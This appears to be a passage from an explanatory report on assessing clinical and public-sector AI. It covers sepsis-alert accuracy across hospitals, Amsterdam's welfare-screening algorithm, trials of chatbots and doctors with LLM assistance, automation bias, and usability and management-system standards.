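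The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let Se be the sensitivity, Sp the specificity and p the prevalence. A randomly chosen patient has sepsis and sets off an alarm with probability Se·p. The probability that the patient has no sepsis but sets off an alarm anyway is (1 − Sp)(1 − p). Every alarm is either correct or false, so the share of correct ones is:

PPV = Se·p / (Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p))

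For Michigan this gives:

(0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 = 0.13

If Michigan's sensitivity and specificity are kept and only the prevalence changes, the PPV rises to 19 percent at a prevalence of 6.4 percent, the figure for Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU). It falls to 6 percent at a prevalence of 1.8 percent, the figure for the MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland. Staff would deal with about 15 false alarms for each correct one at MetroHealth's prevalence, compared with about four at OHSU's, although the program would be equally good at distinguishing patients with the condition from those without it.

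Epic's documentation reports a different measure, the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect program 1. The AUROC depends on neither the threshold nor the prevalence, which makes it convenient for comparing programs but also means that the nurse cannot learn from it how often an alarm is right.

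### One program at four health systems

Wong and colleagues used the same definition of sepsis at every site and set each site's threshold so that the program caught 60 percent of cases. Every site had also fine-tuned the program on its own past patients before switching it on.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
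| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Prevalence | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A score of 30 means different things at Michigan and Emory. If a certification scheme prescribed a threshold of 30 for every hospital, the program would miss more than 40 percent of cases at Michigan and fewer than 40 percent at Emory.

MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but OHSU had the best PPV. MetroHealth's staff see more false alarms for each correct one than OHSU's staff do because sepsis is less common at MetroHealth. According to the formula, about half of MetroHealth's alarms would be correct, almost twice OHSU's share, if sepsis were as common there as at OHSU.

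OHSU's PPV is twice Michigan's, and giving Michigan OHSU's prevalence would close only about half of that gap. The rest comes from OHSU's higher specificity. Prevalence also normally changes along with other features of the patient population. A hospital with more sepsis usually has more patients who are seriously ill with something else, and the program wrongly flags many of them as septic.

The alarms were active during the study, so they may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. This would make the program look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the program was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

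### Differences in patients and records

Even with the same prevalence, two hospitals can differ in their *case mix*, the kinds of patients they treat. Sepsis that patients already have when they arrive is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long, complicated stay. At Emory, 71.5 percent of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9 percent at Michigan.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found the same pattern within one organisation. They ran version 2 of the sepsis model, without showing staff the scores, during 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in the north-eastern United States. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly everyone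 in intensive care has abnormal readings, so the scores of patients with and without sepsis overlap more.

A program's AUROC depends on which patients the test includes. One sepsis program had an AUROC of 0.89 over whole visits, but about two thirds of the patients had come to an emergency department and gone home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, its AUROC was only 0.75. A sepsis program can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis, so including many such patients raises its AUROC.

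Hospitals also record data differently. Epic advises customers to disregard the program's scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30.1 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8 percent at Emory. If we count them as missed, since the program gave no usable warning, the sensitivity falls from 60 percent to about 42 percent at Michigan and 54 percent at Emory. The difference between the hospitals partly reflects how quickly each draws and analyses blood.

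A program can also learn a hospital's recording habits instead of the disease. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a program that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When its developers compared patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the figure fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner model and the urgency of the doctor's order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The program had apparently relied largely on the scanner and the urgency of the order, so a hospital with a single scanner could expect little benefit from it.

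### What counts as a correct alarm

To score a program, someone has to decide which patients really had the condition. Dutta and colleagues compared three established definitions of sepsis. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, and the hospitals had also trained the program on it. US hospitals use SEP-1 to report their quality of care. Public health authorities count cases with the Adult Sepsis Event definition, which requires both sustained antibiotic treatment and failing organs.

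| Definition | Share of visits with sepsis | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The last column summarises the PPV ("precision") over all levels of sensitivity ("recall"). The program does best on SEP-1 by AUROC but best on Sepsis-3 by precision-recall area. It separates SEP-1 cases best, but they are so rare that a larger share of its alarms are false. A program that scored patients at random would get a precision-recall area equal to the prevalence. The actual area is about 13 times the prevalence for SEP-1, 8 times for Sepsis-3 and 6 times for the Adult Sepsis Event, the same order as by AUROC.

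The patients and their scores were identical in all three rows, so the definition of the outcome is part of the setting, just as the patients are. A hospital that wants better quality reports may need different figures for the same program than one that wants earlier treatment.

Studies can use the same name for slightly different definitions of sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if the patient received at least two doses of antibiotics, and measured organ failure with a detailed score called SOFA. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used a shorter version of that score. Both studies call their definition Sepsis-3. Small differences of this kind can change the measured performance considerably, according to *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences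 predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024).

Measured performance also depends on the time window in which an alarm counts as correct. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied version 1 of the model in two emergency departments in Houston, where it raised an alarm during 7,183 visits. The patient developed sepsis within the next six hours in 550 of these visits, a PPV of 7.6 percent, and had sepsis at some point during the visit in 2,253, a PPV of 31.4 percent. But in half of those 2,253 visits, the alarm came after the sepsis had begun.

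Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2, without local tuning, at three Boston-area hospitals and found that the results depended on the unit of counting. When they counted each hospital stay once, using its highest relevant score, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5 percent, or about six false alarms for each correct one. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was about 4 percent, or 24 false alarms for each correct one. Counting by stay may suit a hospital that wants a daily watchlist, but the hourly figure is closer to what nurses will experience if every alarm interrupts them.

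### Developers' figures and outside tests

A buyer often has only the developer's own figures, which come from other hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's figures with 22 outside studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. For version 1 of the sepsis program, Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, while the outside studies averaged 0.65. For a program that predicts which patients are likely to die within about a year, Epic reported 0.89 and the outside studies averaged 0.76. For a program that predicts sudden deterioration, the outside average was 0.79, close to Epic's figure of 0.80.

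Performance at individual sites can differ widely from the average. In one network of nine hospitals, the AUROC of the first sepsis program ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. None of the nine could have known from the average of 0.65 whether its own program was nearly useless or moderately helpful.

Patel and colleagues suggest that the programs were fitted too closely to the hospitals where they were developed, that patients elsewhere differed, or that conditions had changed since. They do not accuse Epic of misreporting. They also warn that studies with poor results may be less likely to be published, in which case the true gap is larger.

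Version 2 has matched Epic's figures more closely. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, which falls inside the range that Wong and colleagues found, and Dutta and colleagues got matching results at Mass General Brigham. Local tuning may be part of the reason, but Tuttle and colleagues measured 0.86 per stay without it, so version 2 may simply be a better program.

### Amsterdam's welfare check

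The difference between testing and actual use can matter even within one organisation. Amsterdam developed a program called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, so the city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and spread the mistaken ones fairly. It trained the program on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

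The city first tried Smart Check on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the program with the city's help and found that it wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones among past cases that had deserved investigation, and doing the reverse among cases that had not. The gap almost disappeared. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the program treats groups more equally than the existing procedure on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do.

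In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted program in a live pilot. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also flagged more people than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The city ended the project in November 2023.

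Lighthouse Reports trace the excess of flags to the threshold. More than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases deserved investigation, that 7 percent of real applications do, and that the program's scores were correct probabilities for the training cases. Smart Check flagged anyone who scored above 0.56:

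Odds at the threshold in training: 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27

Correction for the lower prevalence: 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.075

Odds at the threshold in real use: 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, a probability of about 9 percent

An applicant just over the threshold would thus have had a 9 percent chance of deserving investigation, not the 56 percent implied by the score. The true prevalence may differ from 7 percent, since caseworkers also make mistakes, but the score was clearly too high. Raising the threshold would have corrected for this error.

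The reversed bias is harder to explain. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of people wrongly flagged without necessarily making the groups equal. Chance may be part of the explanation, because 1,600 applications leave fairly few wrongly flagged people in each group. The city had good reason to expect a different result from the earlier test, and discovered the problem only through the pilot.

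Whether a program appears fair also depends on the measure used. The original program flagged 44 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing to deserve investigation, compared with 26 percent of such Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 40 percent of the Dutch and 33 percent of the non-Dutch. Dutch applicants fare better on the first measure and non-Dutch applicants on the second, partly because the data labelled a larger share of non-Dutch applications as worthy of investigation. As the PPV formula implies, a program with the same sensitivity and specificity for two groups will have different PPVs if the prevalence differs. An assessor who certifies such a program as "fair" has to name the measure and the population in which it held.

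After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. The city's analysis had found that caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, so stopping the program did not remove the bias.

### What local tuning can repair

*Local tuning* can mean moving the threshold, rescaling the scores to match the risks at the site, or retraining the program on the site's records. How much it helps depends on why the program performs differently there.

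| Cause | What a site can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Rescale the scores and reset the threshold | If cases are rare, many alarms will be false |
| Threshold | Choose it from local results and the cost of each error | Fewer false alarms mean more missed cases |
| Case mix | Retrain, or set separate thresholds for different groups | Very similar patients stay hard to tell apart |
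| Data recording | Match the data fields, retrain, or change how staff record | The program cannot use a test that nobody has done |
| Outcome definition | Retrain on the definition that fits the purpose | Someone has to choose and defend the definition |

The threshold is the easiest factor to change. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9 for all visits, but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. A single threshold would have suited one of these groups badly.

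Retraining does more, but performance still differs between sites. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had fine-tuned the program, yet the PPV ranged from 13 to 26 percent. The study had no untuned version for comparison, so it is unclear how much larger the differences would have been without fine-tuning. Mass General Brigham had trained the program on about 250,000 of its own visits, but the PPV did not exceed 50 percent at any threshold.

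Tuning also complicates certification. When a hospital fine-tunes the program, it changes the internal parameters, so Michigan and Emory were running different versions under one name. A certifier's test of the version Epic ships would not automatically apply to either. The certifier could assess the tuning procedure instead, but somebody would still have to test the version it produced at each site.

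### Whether a large study can replace local validation

*Local validation* means testing a system on the site's own data and routines before relying on it. Patel and colleagues recommend at least a silent run. The testing takes money and time, and a sceptic might reasonably ask why a hospital should repeat work that others have done well, when hospitals don't repeat drug trials before they prescribe a drug. A program that has succeeded at twenty varied hospitals will probably succeed at the twenty-first.

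Some programs perform consistently across sites. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, describes ultrasound-reading programs trained on 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. The programs performed reliably across centres, scanners and age groups, and did better than expert examiners.

Van Calster and colleagues consider this objection. They accept that consistently good results from dozens of varied sites would be reassuring, but point out that these would not guarantee success at a new one. Local validation guarantees nothing either, so a better reply is that a large study can measure how much sites differ. One programme used 24 groups of patients from 16 countries to test a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19. From the spread of the results, the researchers calculated that at a new site the AUROC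 would probably lie between 0.63 and 0.87, and the number of deaths would probably be between about a quarter and almost twice what the model predicted. A hospital would be reckless to skip its own test when the range is that wide, though a brief check might be enough if the range were narrow.

A program that ranks patients equally well everywhere can still have a different positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct, at each site. In a study of ovarian tumours that Van Calster and colleagues cite, 26 percent of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10 percent at other centres. If a program had a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent at both types of centre, a positive result would be correct 76 percent of the time at the cancer centres and 50 percent of the time elsewhere. A large study can provide the sensitivity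 and specificity, but each centre needs its own prevalence to calculate its PPV.

The sceptic's strongest practical point is that small sites may have too few patients to validate or retrain a system. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller of two groups, those with the condition and those without it. For sepsis, the smaller group is the patients who have it. The two small "critical access" hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' data together had 102 cases in five and a half months under the Sepsis-3 definition, but only 19 under SEP-1. At the SEP-1 rate, they would need almost two and a half years to collect 100 cases between them. Retraining would be harder still, because Epic recommends at least 35,000 visits and the two hospitals had 11,215.

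A small hospital can still use a few weeks of silent running to estimate how many false alarms its staff would face, because patients without sepsis are plentiful. It can also check whether blood counts arrive in time and whether the program reads its records correctly. It would have to estimate sensitivity from the results of similar hospitals, preferably ones that used the same definition and method. That estimate would be uncertain, because the score needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across four health systems.

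## How the people who use a system change its results

The sepsis studies counted an alarm as correct if the patient had or developed sepsis, whether or not a nurse acted on it. But the results of most AI systems also depend on the people who use them, and a test of the program alone doesn't measure whether those people enter incomplete information, misunderstand the answer, ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

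### A trial with members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Chatbots run on *large language models* (LLMs), AI systems that generate text. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to name the medical conditions they considered relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

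The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and registered their design and analysis plan in advance. They randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website. The researchers later added a test in which the models received the full scenarios directly.

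| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose a course of action about as well as the chatbot users did, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

The gap of 60 percentage points is for naming conditions. Choosing what to do matters more to someone who is ill, but the models alone were right only a little over half the time on that task, which left less room for users to do worse. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users on this task could be due to chance.

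In conversations with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of cases, compared with 91 to 99 percent when they had the full scenario. Users often left out necessary information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete, though in seven of those 16 the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also responded inconsistently to similar messages. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in much the same way, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

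More was lost after the model answered. People named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. On average the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than picking at random from the suggestions. When a model lists both migraine and brain haemorrhage, the user still has to decide between them, which is the hardest part of the diagnosis.

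The participants were acting out written scenarios, and someone with real symptoms might describe them better, or worse if frightened. But the control group worked from the same scenarios, so the role-play cannot easily explain why the chatbots failed to help.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test medical knowledge with MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models mostly reached the 60 percent pass mark. In several cases a model scored over 80 percent on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the scenario right. An exam question includes the relevant facts in medical language and lists the possible answers, so it doesn't test whether users mention every relevant symptom or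 interpret the reply correctly.

The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they instructed to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never.

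A simulation that scores too high could still be useful if it showed which scenarios cause trouble. If it did this perfectly, real people would score ten points higher in scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher. For choosing a course of action, real people scored only two to three points higher in those scenarios. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores.

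*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests of these systems begin after somebody has put the patient's problem into words, and calls what the tests leave out the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by asking questions. For 66 of 80 new patients in a 1975 study the paper cites, the referral letter and the patient's own account were enough to reach the diagnosis that doctors finally accepted.

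Exam formats may also make a system look worse than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, underrated the urgency of 51.6 percent of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test forced the model to answer with one of four letters and did not let it ask clarifying questions, which is not how people use a health chatbot.

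### Medical students with one of the same models

Other users have done much better with the same technology. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 students three cases of rheumatic disease. All could use books and websites, and half could also use GPT-4o. The students with GPT-4o put the right diagnosis first in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent for the others.

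| | Trial with the public | Trial with students |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Adults in the UK | Medical students at one German university |
| Cases | Ten common conditions | Three typical cases of rheumatic disease |
| Models | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | GPT-4o |
| What users entered | Whatever they chose | A fixed prompt and the complete case |
| Correct answer | Any named condition on the doctors' list | The right diagnosis in first place |

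Both trials used GPT-4o, so a better model does not explain the better result. The trials differed in their users, cases, procedure and scoring, and nobody can tell from them how much each contributed. The difference between the two results therefore does not measure the value of a medical education.

Roemer and colleagues think the fixed prompt and the instruction to enter the whole case helped. If a student left something out, the supervisor had the student redo the entry, which removed one of the main causes of failure in the trial with the public. The students with GPT-4o had also worked through each case without it first, so they got a second look that the control group did not.

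The students outperformed the model, whose first suggestion was right in 71.6 percent of cases. But this lead came entirely from one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. Eighteen of the 34 students diagnosed her correctly, while the model got it right for only 6 of them and mostly suggested juvenile arthritis instead. Going by the published percentages, in the other two cases combined the model was right 67 times out of 68 and the students 61 times.

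In the same case, consulting the model made the students' diagnoses less accurate. Before consulting it, 25 of the 34 students had the right diagnosis, and afterwards only 18 did. Two students kept the right answer after asking the model about the age limit for juvenile arthritis.

### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

The trial with the public tested models that developers have since replaced. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether the people who use them will do better too. Two large 2026 studies with the public do not settle this, because neither scored the conclusions users drew.

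In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) had 13,917 Fitbit app users describe their own symptoms to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini. One chatbot let the user steer the conversation, and the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. These four were on average about 28 percent more accurate, where an accurate response had the right diagnosis among the chatbot's top five. A chatbot that asks questions can recover much of what users leave out. It remains unclear whether people then pick the right diagnosis from the list. The chatbot that users steered also ran on an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

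*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of chatbot built on the same language model. Clinicians and users both rated the kind designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment higher than the kind with minimal instructions. Product design made a large difference in both studies, so an assessor has to test the product people will use, not only the model inside it. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a completed trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, compares an AI chatbot with ordinary web search and may be a closer successor to the trial with the public.

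There is more evidence of progress for doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, although the model did well alone. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial that randomly assigned 84 doctors to use internet search alone or with a model trained on rare diseases. The model raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points.

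Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, an assistant that cites medical sources, using the model Llama 4 Scout. Forty-six doctors answered questions about skin diseases, saw CORA's answer and sources, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. This was still about five points below the accuracy of CORA itself, which was right in 87.5 percent of the same decisions, as calculated from the published counts.

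Five points is far less than the 60 in the trial with the public, but the newer model may explain little of the difference. CORA received each question in full, so the doctors did not have to describe anything, and they knew enough to judge the reply.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer while seeing suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

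The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly with correct suggestions and 19.8 percent with wrong ones. The most experienced fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. These figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, so part of the fall may reflect the loss of useful help. To measure how often suggestions change a right answer into a wrong one, an experimenter needs to know what the person would have answered without them.

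Chanda and colleagues recorded 48 decisions in which the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their answer in 31 of these and gave it up in 17. They were more likely to give it up when the sources seemed to support CORA. They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one source supported the wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where no source seemed to support it.

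The doctors therefore checked the evidence, as a careful user should, and the check misled them. The experiment did not assign convincing sources at random, so the questions with convincing sources may simply have been harder. Doctors who had already committed to an answer may also resist bad advice better than doctors who see the advice first, so the problem may be worse in ordinary use.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

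Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider builds them in or specifies what the deployer should do, and the Act gives deployers their own duties on staffing and training.

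The article does not require a test with users or set how many errors they must catch, so an assessor could accept a warning about automation bias in the user manual as sufficient, or could ask for evidence that users catch errors. Two trials suggest that the assessor should ask for the evidence.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. One group could consult unaltered ChatGPT answers, and the other could consult answers in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. The group with the flawed answers scored 14 points lower after statistical adjustment. Using the answers was optional, but about 70 percent of both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When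 AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the 14 points reflect the loss of correct advice rather than the effect of the errors. Even so, the doctors did not reliably avoid being misled, despite their training.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1 and again inserted errors in three of six cases. Half of the 72 doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each answer, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors. A provider could build such a signal into a product and test it in the same way. The traffic light can help only if the other models give the wrong answer a low rating, and they would probably give a green light to a mistake they all share.

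### Usability testing for medical devices

Makers of medical devices already have a standard method for testing with users. The International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 62366-1, *Application of usability engineering to medical devices*, in 2015 and amended it in 2020. A manufacturer that wanted to sell a chatbot for assessing symptoms at home would proceed broadly as follows.

1. It writes a *use specification*, which describes the intended users, the patients and the place of use. Here the users are adults without medical training, perhaps in pain, typing on a phone.
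2. It looks for *use errors* that could cause harm. For example, a user might report a headache without saying that it began within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain.
3. It describes how such an error could arise and what would follow, in a *hazard-related use scenario*. In this one, the chatbot recommends rest and the user stays in bed.
4. It tries out early designs and corrects them, which the standard calls *formative evaluation*. The chatbot might now ask how quickly the headache began.
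5. It tests the finished interface on the scenarios it has selected, which is the *summative evaluation*. If this takes the form of a usability test, the participants must represent the intended users, and the plan must describe the test conditions and any training that participants get beforehand.

The standard applies the same procedure to infusion pumps, inhalers and software because it lets the manufacturer define the intended users, select the scenarios and decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. It also does not set a number of participants. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends at least 15 from each distinct group of users in its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*.

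Fifteen people are enough to find common problems. If one user in ten makes a certain error, the chance that at least one of 15 participants makes it is:

1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 0.79

If one user in fifty makes a particular error, a test with fifteen users has a 26 percent chance of revealing it. An infusion pump shows every user the same screens, but a chatbot can give different replies to nearly identical messages, so fifteen conversations with a chatbot have to reveal differences between replies as well as between users.

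The choice of scenarios matters even more. A test in which the chatbot always gives good advice cannot reveal automation bias. The manufacturer has to include scenarios in which the advice is wrong, as the trials in Pakistan did, and an assessor can check whether the test includes them.

A certified device may still do little for the people who use it. Roemer and colleagues took their three cases from an earlier study of Ada, a symptom checker certified as a medical product. Ada did not significantly improve students' diagnostic accuracy in the earlier study, whereas GPT-4o, which had no such certificate, did in the later one. The two studies tested different students several years apart, so their results are not directly comparable. Ada's certification may not have required it to improve students' diagnoses.

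### The cost of testing with users

One objection to testing with people is that it is too slow and expensive for products that change every month. The registry entry for the traffic-light trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gives a start date of 17 January 2026, and the results appeared about five months later. By the time of *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a comparison of ChatGPT's answers to health questions, the default model was already GPT-5.3.

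Results also may not carry over between products that use the same model. *Challenges of Auditing* points out that ChatGPT, ChatGPT Health and the interface for programmers can run the same model with different instructions, tools and safeguards. Bean and colleagues used the programmers' interface and their own chat window, so their figures for GPT-4o do not strictly apply to the ChatGPT app of the time. The Oxford Internet Institute, where several of them work, compares testing AI with real users to clinical trials of new medicines. The comparison fits the stakes, but an AI product, unlike a medicine, can change after its trial.

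Testing a system with users is less expensive than it sounds. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, and collected their data in under eight weeks. The article took another 16 months to appear, but a manufacturer or assessor does not have to wait for a journal. Repeating a test costs less because the scenarios and scoring already exist. Suppose 34 percent of users name a relevant condition with the old version and 54 percent with the new one. Testing about 95 people per version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, for about £430 in payments to participants. Detecting a rise of only five percentage points would take about 1,450 people per version. These payments exclude staff time and platform fees, and doctors cost much more to recruit than members of the public.

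Asking users whether they like the product is a poor substitute for testing it, though it costs less. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between users' ratings and clinicians' ratings. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, had five doctors put real clinical questions to language models and found that the doctors' satisfaction did not depend on whether the cited literature was accurate or relevant.

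Benchmarks remain useful for rejecting weak systems early. A chatbot that gets the diagnosis wrong when it has all the facts is unlikely to do better with a user who leaves some of them out. A manufacturer can run benchmarks on every new version in a day, then test with people only the versions that pass and that change what users see or how the system responds to them.

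## Assessing the organisation as well as the product

A test with users might show that nurses stop responding to an alarm after too many false ones. Only the organisation that runs the program can act on this, by raising the threshold, retraining the staff or switching the program off. It also decides who reads the output, and it may not notice when the program gets worse. An assessor who examines only the product will not learn how the organisation handles these tasks.

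An established way to assess an organisation is to audit its management system. However, the AI Act requires such a system only from the provider, and arrangements for assessing the deployer are patchier.

### What a management-system certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out what an AI management system must contain. An organisation that wants a certificate writes an AI policy, sets objectives, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and chooses controls to deal with those risks. It records in a *statement of applicability* which controls it has adopted and why it has left others out. Companies that build AI can seek the certificate, as can organisations that only use AI, such as hospitals.

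A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors. ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) presents it as a way to make these audits consistent and credible. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reprints many of the standard's clauses in its checklist for certification bodies, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

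Suppose a hospital applies for a certificate that covers its use of a sepsis program. In the first stage, the auditors read the hospital's documents to understand how it has designed its management system. In the second, they interview staff, watch them work and read records to find out whether the management system works in practice, but they do not have to run the program on patient records. They must also confirm that the hospital "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". For example, if the hospital's policy requires a committee to review false alarms every month, the auditors look for the minutes and ask what the committee did about a month with many false alarms.

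The certificate therefore does not show how often alarms are right. A hospital where most alarms are false can pass if it measures the share that are false and responds as its own rules require. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services, and the holder may not put the certification mark on a product.

A certificate also covers only the activities in its scope. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for a specified list of services and tells customers that they are not "automatically certified by association". A hospital that builds a tool on one of those services still has to show that it manages the tool properly.

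Context enters the audit mainly through the auditors' knowledge. NABCB's checklist requires every auditor to know the processes, risks and practices of the client's sector. The team as a whole must be able to use signs of serious harm to people to work out which part of the management system failed. But each auditor needs only four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection and one year with AI systems. Someone with that background can check whether the hospital followed its procedure for choosing a threshold, but may not notice that the threshold is bad. The certification body can add a technical expert to advise the team, but the expert does not audit.

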